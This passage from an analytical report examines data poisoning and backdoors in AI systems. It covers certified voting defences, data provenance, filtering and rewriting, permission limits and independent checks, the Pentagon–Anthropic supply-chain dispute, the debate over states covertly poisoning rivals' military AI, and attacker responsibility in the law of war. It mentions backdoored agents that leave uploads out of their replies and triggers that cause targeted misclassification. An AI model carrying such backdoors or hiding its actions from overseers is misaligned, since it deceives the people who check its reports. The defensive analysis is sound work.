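A better design may not improve these figures much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient training method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

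*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to text, for data used in post-training. It distinguishes preventing any change to the output from preventing a particular harmful output, which is often easier. Suppose 700 models vote to pay the right client, 300 vote to refuse, and none votes to pay the adversary. Switching about 200 votes to refusal could block the payment, but redirecting it to the adversary would take about 350, because that option starts with no votes.

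Researchers have obtained guarantees for an agent's use of software tools when an adversary changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In trials with real backdoors, voting cut the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote is impractical for frontier models, the largest and most capable. If 1,000 models share a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, each gets 10 billion, enough for about 500 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. That is smaller than the smallest model Souly and colleagues trained, and a vote among weak models can only produce answers that at least one of them could have found.

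The developer could instead train 1,000 huge models, each on a small group of data, but the models would learn poorly, and the deployer would have to run all 1,000 for every answer. Ghitu and Wicker identify running all the models as the main practical obstacle. Training every model on the whole corpus would make each one more capable but remove the guarantee, because one corrupted document could then affect every vote. If the models share a pretrained base and the developer splits only the post-training data, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the base.

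### Keeping corruption out of training

Prevention starts with knowing where data came from. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), recommends that government agencies require integrity checks and records of origin while developers are making datasets and models, not only when the system is deployed. A record can show that a file is the one its supplier released, but not that the supplier was honest. If someone later discovers corruption, the developer can use good records to identify which models to withdraw and whose other data to distrust.

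Records are most useful for small collections from known sources, such as a military's own photographs of vehicles, and least useful for the web. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and outside models that AI development depends on. Strict checks also exclude legitimate material. Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues could still download failed a check of their digital fingerprints.

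Filtering forces an adversary to plant more poisoned documents. If a filter removes a share c of them, an adversary who needs m in the corpus must plant about m/(1 − c). A filter that removes 99% raises the number from 250 to 25,000, which may deter a hobbyist but not a state with automated websites. Few filters remove that much, and the ones Graf and colleagues studied rejected poisoned comments at about the same rate as ordinary ones. Clarke and colleagues also found that matching clean data can strengthen the poison that remains, so an attack can still work after filtering.

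A developer can rewrite suspicious data instead of discarding it. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example, guided by similar examples from a harmless collection. They tested five kinds of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%, with results ranging from 16.5% for one model to 44.6% for another. Total running time rose by 38.5% in one test.

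The accompanying proof shows only that rewriting with harmless examples is more likely to produce harmless text than rewriting without them, so it gives no upper bound on the remaining risk. The method also adds another model that an adversary could corrupt.

Even clean data does not protect against someone who interferes with the training itself. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss requiring the company that trains a model to prove mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, because their second result shows that the company can corrupt the model by tampering with those numbers alone. The client could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest.

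Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also suits only a client who knows how the training should go and is just renting computers. Most deployers lack that expertise, which is why they buy a finished model. The method would also certify training on poisoned data, so it can supplement checks on the data but not replace them.

### When the deployer does not trust the maker

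In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, a supply-chain risk, treating it as a possible adversary. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026), the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

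Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

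The government's argument has force as a threat model. A maker has more access to its model than any other adversary, an army may depend on the model when lives are at stake, and inspection cannot reliably show that the maker hasn't corrupted it. But every maker can influence its models, so this ability alone doesn't distinguish Anthropic from whichever company replaces it. Openly asking for limits on use also differs from hiding a backdoor, because the deployer can see the request and plan around it. To treat one supplier as riskier than another, a deployer needs evidence about its conduct, its intentions or who can put pressure on it. Alternatively, the deployer can limit the damage any supplier's model could do.

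### Limiting what a corrupted system can do

Restricted permissions can give a guarantee that does not depend on the model. For example, a hospital could let the agent that clears old files off its server move them to a holding area for 30 days, but not delete anything or connect to outside addresses. If a backdoor makes the agent try to download an adversary's program, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the connection fails even if no one suspects the model. This protects against all four grades of adversary, unless the adversary also controls the software that enforces the permissions.

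The agent can still cause harm through the actions it is permitted to take. It could move a patient's records during surgery, and a 30-day holding area is little help to a surgeon who needs them immediately. Permissions also restrict useful work. A coding agent has to produce code that other people will run, so isolating its computer does not make the code safe. An army can confine an autonomous weapon to a certain area and period, but within those limits a wrong label can still lead it to kill someone.

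An independent check can catch some of these errors. Suppose a targeting system and a second classifier each mistake a bus for a tank 1% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both make the mistake once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each system's errors come from a shared source, such as the same poisoned dataset, both fail about 11 times in 10,000. If they are copies of one corrupted model, both fail 100 times in 10,000, and the second adds no protection. A deployer adding a second check should therefore choose a model with different data and a different maker, or a check that uses no learned model, such as a map of bus routes.

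Human approval works only if the person has evidence that the system did not produce. An officer may notice the bus in the original image, but not if the system shows only the words "tank, 97%". A person who approved an agent's actions from its own summary would have missed the uploads that Pallakonda and colleagues' agents left out of their replies. The person also needs time, and nobody can carefully examine thousands of commands an hour.

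Ghitu and Wicker suggest that their system could mark the parts of a proposed bank transfer, such as the account number, that a small amount of poisoned data could have changed, so the user can check them by hand. This still requires the expensive voting, but a bank might pay for it on large transfers.

Hershkovitz advises those responsible for government systems to assume that some poisoning will occur, to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty, and not to rely on any single defence. The memorandum also recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable. Such exercises would show whether requiring human approval catches errors in practice.

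The advice suits systems that have a workable fallback. An intelligence office can return to reading the original reports, and a hospital can keep paper copies of its dosing tables. A missile-defence system with seconds to respond may have no fallback. Before using any system, a deployer can assume that it is corrupted and work out the worst thing it could do with its current permissions. If that outcome is unacceptable and no independent check would stop it in time, the deployer should reduce the system's permissions or not use it.

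## Whether states should corrupt a rival's AI in peacetime

A state that wants to corrupt a rival's AI has good reason to act in peacetime, while the rival is still collecting data and training models. Lawyers and strategists disagree about whether states should do this.

### Disabling a system and corrupting it

A state can stop a rival's AI system from working, or leave it running and make its answers wrong. On 1 March 2026 Iran openly attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the damage caused outages across the region, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. People who lose a service know it and can look for a substitute.

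The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne traced the sabotage software fast16 to 2005 and found that it altered the results of high-precision calculation software. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks that a state almost certainly built it, probably the United States, and used it against Iran years before Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its effects could range from faulty research to catastrophic damage to equipment. Fast16 also spread by itself so that computers across a facility would produce the same wrong results, which means an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would not have found the error.

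Fast16 tampered with ordinary software and not with a learned model, but the strategy is the one that advocates of data poisoning now propose.

### The case for covert poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should corrupt the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia before any war starts. It could, for example, teach their drones to misidentify American vehicles. He argues that poisoning takes few resources, while detecting and repairing it takes the rival many. Poisoning could also make the rival's officers distrust their systems and go back to slower human decisions. He describes the goal as "controlled degradation of decision-making quality" and rejects "indiscriminate malfunction".

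He proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis. It covers covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. The president must approve such an operation, and Congress must receive notice.

Conti thinks an engineer working inside the rival's programme would have the best chance of success, though this is also the hardest and riskiest method. Agents could also reach a laboratory, a military contractor or a store of training data. He also sees an opportunity because over 90% of the Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there after graduating. Their staying also limits that opportunity, since they are not training models in China.

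He accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime, but wants planners to follow its principles as a matter of policy. In his view, they should corrupt a model that identifies military vehicles but not systems that support civilians, and design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. They should also be modest about what poisoning achieves, since it may make misidentification more likely but cannot ensure it.

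### What international law forbids

Corn and Jensen ask only whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development, and say they do not advocate it. Their argument appears in a book chapter, *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), and a later summary.

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except with consent, with Security Council authorisation, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Even Stuxnet's status is unsettled, since many lawyers call it a use of force but no state has officially done so.

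A rival's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack, so the United States could not justify sabotaging it as self-defence. In most cases, developing AI isn't an unlawful intervention either, so the United States could not defend the sabotage as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may use in response to another state's breach of the law. Without either justification, the sabotage itself would have to be lawful.

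Corrupting a rival's AI in peacetime could break the rule against intervention, which prohibits coercive acts that concern the target's *domaine réservé*, the matters that each state may decide for itself. Corn and Jensen say that whether an act is coercive depends on what the saboteur intends. If the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's actions or take away one of its protected powers, that might qualify, but the rule might not apply if it only made a model less accurate. They conclude that international law has no rule against cyber sabotage as such, just as it has none against espionage, though particular operations could be unlawful.

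The coercion test favors secret operations. A government that doesn't know about the sabotage cannot give in to it, so a well-hidden operation is harder to describe as coercion than an open threat. The test also takes little account of damage. Corrupted data could lead to many deaths years later without pressuring any government to change a policy.

States also disagree about whether a cyber operation that uses neither force nor coercion can violate sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) compares their positions.

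| Position | Who holds it | What violates sovereignty | Does poisoning qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access is enough | France, the African Union | Any unauthorised entry into computer systems on another state's territory | Yes, from the moment of entry |
| Harmful effects are necessary | Japan, most Western states and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of cyber law | Physical damage, loss of function, or interference with inherently governmental work | Difficult to show before the fault appears |
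| No separate rule yet | The United Kingdom | Only the rule against intervention applies | Probably not, because the target can still choose its policies |

The United States has avoided choosing a position and says that an operation may violate the law "in certain circumstances". Kurosaki thinks international law is moving towards the first position. But even that position does not cover an adversary that posts false text on its own public website and waits for a rival's crawler to collect it, because the adversary has not entered anyone's computers.

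A state that keeps its freedom to poison others gives up some of its own protection. It cannot take countermeasures unless the other side has acted unlawfully. It can take lawful but unfriendly steps, such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats. It can also plead necessity, but this requires a grave and imminent danger, which is hard to prove for a backdoor that has done nothing yet. Kurosaki gives the example of a trial that Britain hosted in April 2023, in which British, American and Australian drones shared a network and the teams retrained their AI models in flight. If an adversary had poisoned that system, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty.

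### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead treat sabotage as a way to keep the peace. They consider a race to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might dominate all the others, or lose control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to get there first, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

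A state sabotaging a rival's AI could begin by secretly tampering with a model's parameters or training data, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also includes model poisoning in this escalation, and argues that the standoff between rivals is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

Critics doubt that either side could see enough of the other's AI work to know when to sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* objects that AI improves gradually, so no single event resembles a missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud-computing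 service. Sabotage would then damage a project that threatened nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that states can draw a line at fully autonomous AI research, that a vague threat can still deter, and that inspections could make the line more precise over time.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a rival. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Delay may not deter a government that believes its survival is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful because the rival must spend money on protection instead of research.

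The dispute over escalation is harder to settle. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might judge sabotage too dangerous to attempt. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. Corn and Jensen read the law differently, finding that ordinary AI development doesn't justify self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, which in effect concedes that present norms do not support them.

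In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates that if America leads, there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then sabotage American projects effectively, and a 60% chance that America would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen and development slows by at least six months.

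Poisoning is an awkward way to slow or deter a rival's AI project. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly notice interference and return to an earlier copy. This applies to poison that makes the whole model worse. A narrow backdoor can leave test scores intact, as it did in Hu and colleagues' agents, but it doesn't slow the project, and it helps deter the rival only if the rival learns of it. Delaney suggests that China could plant backdoors in American training runs "or claim that they have done so", which might stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive work.

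Poisoning could also cause the loss of control that the proposal is meant to prevent. A saboteur who corrupted the training of a far more capable model might, through emergent misalignment, make it more dangerous instead of less useful, a risk that does not arise from cutting the power to a data centre. The size of this risk is unknown because emergent misalignment has varied so much between models.

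Removing covert options from the escalation ladder also carries a risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends *Superintelligence Strategy*, favors deterrence over a race but warns that if AI projects become very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### The case for restraint

White objects to peacetime poisoning first because of a legal gap created by its timing. The law of armed conflict applies only once there is an armed conflict, and harm that appears during a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law. A wartime poisoning operation may count as an attack if its planners can reasonably expect it to injure people, but those rules do not cover the same operation carried out in peacetime two years earlier. Human rights law covers some of the gap, but White notes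 that it has limited reach outside a state's own territory and depends on showing which state was responsible.

White also contrasts poisoned data with poisoned fuel. Contaminating the petrol for an armoured vehicle does little harm to civilians, but corrupted data can reach hospitals or aid agencies through shared datasets. The damage is also hard to undo, because developers may be unable to remove what a model has learned in the way a mechanic can drain a fuel tank.

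White turns to the Martens Clause to fill the legal gap. The clause is named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Under it, people remain protected by principles drawn from custom, humanity and the public conscience where treaties provide no rule. Lawyers have never agreed on its force. Some think it adds nothing to existing law, some treat it as a guide to interpretation, and others believe it can forbid conduct by itself.

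Applying the clause in peacetime is even more doubtful. On the orthodox view, it belongs to the law of war and, like the rest of that law, does not apply when there is no war. White replies that the clause refers to "cases not covered" by existing rules, and that the International Court of Justice relied on it when considering nuclear weapons, which older treaties had not anticipated. This shows that the clause can deal with new weapons, but it is weaker support for applying the clause in peacetime, because the clause comes from treaties about the conduct of war and the court was considering the use of weapons.

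White admits that the clause supplies no detailed rules for operations below the threshold of war and would not solve the problem of proving who acted. It does raise the questions of whether the harm is foreseeable, how essential the affected systems are to civilians, and whether anyone can control or reverse the damage. Corrupting medical dosing records would do badly on all three. Corrupting a closed collection of tank photographs would do better on the first two, but the planners would still have to explain how they could undo the damage.

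Other advocates of restraint rely on strategy more than law. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its own AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race to advanced AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Both address that race rather than the poisoning of battlefield systems. Resilience would also protect against poisoning without requiring anyone's weapons to malfunction, but it would not give an army the offensive advantage that Conti wants.

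### Whether a saboteur can control the effects

Conti's distinction between controlled degradation and indiscriminate malfunction holds only if the saboteur can control what the corrupted system does. The insider he prefers would make that easier, because an engineer in a military programme knows what data the developers use and what the model is for, and can poison the data without going through public datasets. If only American forces displayed the trigger, such as an unusual marking on their vehicles, the effect could be fairly precise.

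His other methods are less precise. He also recommends small distortions that build up gradually to avoid detection, and these have no trigger to limit when they take effect. Designing a trigger for "clearly defined" military situations is also hard. Hughes and colleagues had the model, so they could discover that their Joe Biden backdoor also responded to other presidents, but a saboteur may never get to test the rival's finished system.

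Even a precise error can have effects that the saboteur does not control, because the rival will adapt. Suppose a drone observes 90 civilian lorries and ten American armoured vehicles, and the poison makes it label five of the armoured vehicles as civilian lorries, so that it reports 95 lorries. If the rival's commanders realise that armoured vehicles are getting through, they may order the drones to fire on lorries too. The poison would then have worked as intended but put civilians in more danger, because 90 of those 95 targets would be civilian.

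If a state plants a backdoor in a rival's AI in peacetime, circumstances may change before any war begins. The rival may sell the system to another country, adapt it for policing a border, or settle its dispute with the state that planted the backdoor. A government that no longer wants the backdoor to work can warn the rival, but this would reveal the operation and might expose the engineer who carried it out, while keeping quiet would leave the danger in place.

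### Whether a rival would stop using a suspect system

The fourth premise of the argument is that the deployer uses the system for consequential tasks anyway, and there is good evidence of such use. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI that guides military decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries cannot easily give up AI.

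Whether a deployer would continue after it began to suspect corruption is a separate matter. Let q be the probability, in the deployer's judgement, that the system is corrupt. Let b be what it gains from a sound system compared with its best alternative, and c what it loses by relying on a corrupt one. Using the system is worthwhile if (1 − q)·b > q·c, which is the same as

q < b / (b + c)

If a corrupt system would do nine times as much harm as a sound one would do good, the deployer should stop using it once it thinks corruption is more than 10% likely. If a war makes a sound system so valuable that the benefit equals the harm, the deployer should keep using it until corruption is more likely than not. An army that has dismissed its human analysts also benefits more from a sound system, because its alternative is worse.

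The deployer may count only its own losses in c. Suppose that including harm to bystanders would raise c from 9b to 99b. A deployer that counted everyone would stop using the AI at a 1% chance of corruption, while one that counted only its own side would continue up to 10%. Between 1% and 10%, an army that ignored bystanders would keep using the AI even though the expected harm, including harm to bystanders, outweighed the benefit.

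Conti concedes that rivals may go on using the systems his plan compromises, "especially if they still yield destructive results". He counts this as a benefit because the systems would perform worse, and he lists misfires among the results. But a corrupted weapon that misfires can also kill people neither side meant to harm. His proposal is safest for bystanders when the rival withdraws the system, but some of the advantage he expects depends on the rival continuing to use it.

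He also wants the poison to remain hidden and the rival to lose confidence, and these aims conflict. A rival that notices nothing has no reason to distrust its system, and any sign of trouble that makes it distrustful may also prompt an investigation. Delaney suggests merely claiming to have planted a backdoor, which would avoid corrupting anything. But a false claim is easy to make, so the rival may ignore it unless the claimant offers proof, and proof would help the rival repair its system.

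There is little evidence of how states actually react when they learn that their technology has been corrupted. Weiss only predicted that a leak would make the Soviets distrust the technology they had stolen. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about AI competition, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. These games were about development, and MIRI calls the sample limited. No government has publicly described finding a poisoned military model and deciding what to do about it. A deployer will almost certainly keep using a corrupted system while the corruption stays hidden. If the deployer discovers it, the decision depends on how good the alternative is, and the deployer may keep the system for supply planning but remove it from targeting.

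### Retaliation and misplaced blame

A state that poisons its rivals' data should expect them to do the same. Conti acknowledges that the United States is particularly vulnerable because its military and related industries use open-source, commercial and foreign data. He concludes that the country needs to prepare both attack and defence. But the ability to poison a rival's data does not protect a state's own data, and the threat of retaliation does little to deter an adversary that expects to stay hidden. If the United States poisoned public datasets to reach a rival, it could also corrupt models that American companies train on the same data.

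Retaliation can fall on the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style and methods, making an attack harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence by sabotage does not depend on identifying the saboteur, since the prospect of losing a project discourages states from attempting it, whoever the saboteur might be. This answers an objection about deterrence, but a third country could still be punished by mistake. A government that has lost soldiers or a costly system may want to punish someone even when its evidence is poor.

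A rival government may also mistake an accident for sabotage. If its AI systems make 50 serious errors in a year and poisoning causes one of them, it will be wrong 49 times if it suspects sabotage every time. Such mistakes will be more common if other states have publicly defended poisoning, because the accusation will then seem more plausible.

Conti worries that if a corrupted system kills civilians, the rival will blame the United States, especially if it finds signs of interference. He recommends careful targeting and an information campaign prepared in advance. Few people would believe a denial from a government with a known poisoning programme, even if it were true. An army whose carelessness led a drone to fire on a market could also blame a foreign backdoor, and investigators have no test that could reliably rule one out.

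## Who is responsible when a corrupted system harms people

An army that blames a foreign backdoor for civilian deaths is claiming that somebody corrupted its weapon and that the saboteur should be held legally responsible for the deaths. The second claim can be wrong even if the first is true. In an armed conflict, legal responsibility depends heavily on which side carried out the "attack", because the strictest duties to protect civilians fall on the attacker.

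### What counts as an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the ...". In the treaty, "adversary" means the opposing side, so the adversary of someone who corrupts a weapon is the side that deploys it.

Altering training data can have violent effects, even though the act itself is not violent. *Scenario 27*, in which the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE analyses a case of hacked missiles, describes wide agreement that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or damage objects. Several states, including Norway, Switzerland and the United States, also count foreseeable indirect harm. For example, if an operation cuts off a hospital's electricity, they count the resulting deaths of patients in intensive care.

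States disagree about whether disabling something without physically damaging it counts as an attack. Denmark, Israel and Peru consider only physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan and others think that stopping the target from working can be enough. Governments could therefore disagree about whether poisoning a gun's AI so that it ignores enemy soldiers is an attack on the gun. Kwik thinks the answer would rarely matter to civilians, because a gun that ignores its targets puts few of them at extra risk.

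An attacker has three main duties. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

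A party that corrupts an opponent's weapon but is not legally the attacker has lighter duties. It must still take "constant care" to spare civilians in all its military operations, so Kwik thinks it may not corrupt a weapon when this will obviously make the weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. But it does not have to weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military advantage, which is the test that would most often rule out the corruption.

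Perfidy means betraying an enemy's trust by pretending to have legal protection, such as that of a Red Cross worker. An army might poison the AI in an enemy's gun so that it labels the army's own soldiers as Red Cross staff. Kwik leans towards thinking that this is not perfidy, because a machine only executes its program and has no trust to betray. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human officer sees the false label and cancels a strike.

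### Three answers to who the attacker is

The *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), written by a group of experts, is influential but does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon, for example by hacking it, becomes responsible for its use, to the extent that they control it and for as long as they do.

The commentary also covers a hacker who only interferes with the weapon. This hacker is responsible for the consequences if they knowingly direct the weapon at targets of their choice, or if they intend it to attack civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the hacking has the foreseeable but unintended effect of making the other side's attacks indiscriminate, it probably conflicts with the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. The commentary does not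 expressly say who the attacker is in that case. Kwik infers that it is still the deployer, and the experts' phrase "the adverse party's attack(s)" supports his inference.

According to Kwik, the British military lawyer William Boothby uses "parry" to mean deflecting an attack's violence away from its intended target without choosing where it goes instead. Boothby thinks whoever deployed the weapon remains the attacker, since the person parrying is not trying to use the weapon as their own. If that person effectively chooses what the weapon hits, or what kind of thing it hits, their action is no longer a parry.

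Kwik would treat the adversary as the attacker whenever it can foresee that the corrupted weapon will cause death, injury or destruction. His main reason is that even a reasonable deployer often can't notice the corruption before the weapon fires. If only the deployer has an attacker's duties, nobody who knows about the danger has to reduce it. The adversary knows about it and could, for example, activate a backdoor only when few civilians are nearby. Kwik adds that an adversary still has these duties even if it doesn't care whether the weapon hits soldiers, civilians or trees.

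Kwik considers backdoors the kind of corruption most likely to count as an attack, because of the control they give the adversary. General poisoning is less likely to count, because its effects are harder to foresee and the delay makes it more reasonable to expect the deployer to check the system.

The point about delay fits poorly with Kwik's main reason, because an extra month of testing may not help if a careful deployer often can't find the corruption. His view of backdoors also works best when the adversary supplies the trigger, since the adversary has little control over who gets hurt when something ordinary sets the backdoor off.

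### A gun beside a market

Suppose two states are at war. One of them, the deployer, guards a base with an automatic gun that fires at people it classifies as armed attackers. Engineers working for the other state alter the gun's training data. A month later, the deployer moves the gun to a post beside a village market in territory it controls. The gun mistakes shopping bags for rifles and kills twelve people.

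The table shows which side would count as the attacker under each approach, depending on what the adversary knew and wanted.

| The adversary's knowledge and aim | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted the gun to kill shoppers | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| It planted a backdoor and set it off to make the gun fire at the market | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
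| It wanted the gun to waste ammunition and knew about the market | Deployer, unless the adversary intended indiscriminate fire | Deployer | Adversary |
| It wanted the gun to waste ammunition but did not know where the gun would go | Deployer, unless the adversary intended indiscriminate fire | Deployer | Probably the deployer |

The approaches differ most clearly when the adversary knows about the market but only wants the gun to waste ammunition. Under Kwik's approach, the adversary must weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage, and wasting a few hundred rounds could hardly justify killing twelve people. Under the Oslo Manual, the adversary might avoid that calculation if it does not intend indiscriminate fire. This distinction is narrow, because an adversary that wants a gun to fire at anything except its own soldiers comes close to intending indiscriminate fire.

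Even under Kwik's approach, the deployer probably still counts as the attacker when the adversary doesn't know where the gun will go. Kwik discusses a similar case, in which the deployer will use a weapon a month after the poisoning. He considers the harm too abstract to be foreseeable, because the adversary can't reasonably be expected to make proportionality calculations for hypothetical future uses, though it may still have breached its duty of constant care.

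This argument is stronger for one gun than for a fleet. Suppose the deployer runs the same model on 200 guns, and each has an independent 5% chance of ending up beside a crowd. The chance that none does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. The adversary can't know which crowd will be in danger, but it can be almost certain that at least one will be. Kwik admits that the level of certainty the law requires is hard to determine. Poisoning a whole fleet could escape his test if the adversary must foresee deaths at a particular market, but it could count as an attack if the adversary only has to foresee civilian deaths somewhere.

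The market's location also matters. CCDCOE concludes that even a state that deliberately redirects an incoming missile into a neighbourhood it controls is not carrying out an attack, because the violence is not directed against the opposing side. If the adversary controlled the territory where the market was, it might therefore not be the attacker under any of the three approaches. It would still have duties under human rights law, including the duty to respect the right to life. By CCDCOE's reasoning, the British agents who misled the Germans about where the V-1s were landing would not have been attacking London's suburbs, even if today's treaty had applied.

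Both sides may also be trying to control a weapon when it hits civilians. The Oslo Manual accepts that it may then be impossible to attribute responsibility to either side. CCDCOE cites Boothby's more flexible view that the balance of responsibility depends on the circumstances. His view seems more useful for a weapon whose AI has been poisoned, since the adversary and a careless deployer can both contribute to the same deaths.

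### What the deployer still owes

The deployer keeps its duties even when the adversary counts as the attacker. One side's breach of international humanitarian law never excuses a breach by the other. Kwik expects the deployer to keep checking whether its systems are reliable, but holds it responsible only for corruption it could have foreseen and identified.

Before a new weapon enters service, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but has its own review policies. Under these policies, three senior officials must verify that an autonomous weapon meets criteria for reliability and human judgement before it enters formal development, as Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of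 Armed Conflict* (2025).

Bobenrieth notes that the US military does not class every cyber capability as a weapon, so some may not go through the legal review that weapons do. A language model that summarises intelligence reports might not get that review, even though a false summary could lead an officer to bomb the wrong building.

Bobenrieth also reports the conclusions of an expert panel on AI-enabled cyber operations. The panel thought AI might not change how the law applies but would make states' existing duties more complex, which it described as mainly a difference of degree. For example, a state that uses AI to predict civilian harm has to be confident in the information the system uses and protect the training data from poisoning.

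A state can't pass these duties to a contractor or an ally. Bobenrieth suggests that governments could require compliance with the law of armed conflict in their contracts, which would encourage companies to consider it early in development. A state that acquires an AI system from another state still has to meet its own legal obligations.

In the market case, the deployer's legal position depends partly on what it did in the month before the shooting. If it traced the data to trusted suppliers, tested the gun on crowded streets and found nothing wrong, it may have met its review duty in good faith. Kwik accepts that a deployer can do all this and still field a poisoned weapon. If it took images from an unknown source and checked nothing, a breach is much easier to prove.

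The deployer has the weakest defence if it had a warning. Suppose that in its first week the gun aimed at an unarmed man carrying a bag, and the officer in charge left it switched on. The deployer then had reason to suspect a fault, even if nobody suspected sabotage, and could have prevented the later deaths. The panel thought commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving unexpectedly and decide in real time whether they can still lawfully use it.

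A commander may also face criminal charges. In 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who violated the laws of war. Under today's rules, commanders can be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates would break the law and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI-controlled gun is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, but a commander might be responsible for failing to stop an operator who recklessly kept using it, and for deciding to deploy it.

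Under Rule 44 of the Oslo Manual, everyone involved in an operation is responsible for their own part, which can include people further down the chain of command who prepared the software or loaded the data. Negligence is likely to bring disciplinary measures, while recklessness may be a crime. The experts also warn that a supervisor watching too many weapons at once may be unable to take the precautions the law requires. The officers who assigned the work then share responsibility.

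### When an honest mistake is not a breach

A state is responsible for a wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' conduct is attributable to their state, so the main difficulty in the market case is establishing a breach. A state does not necessarily break the law when its forces kill civilians by mistake.

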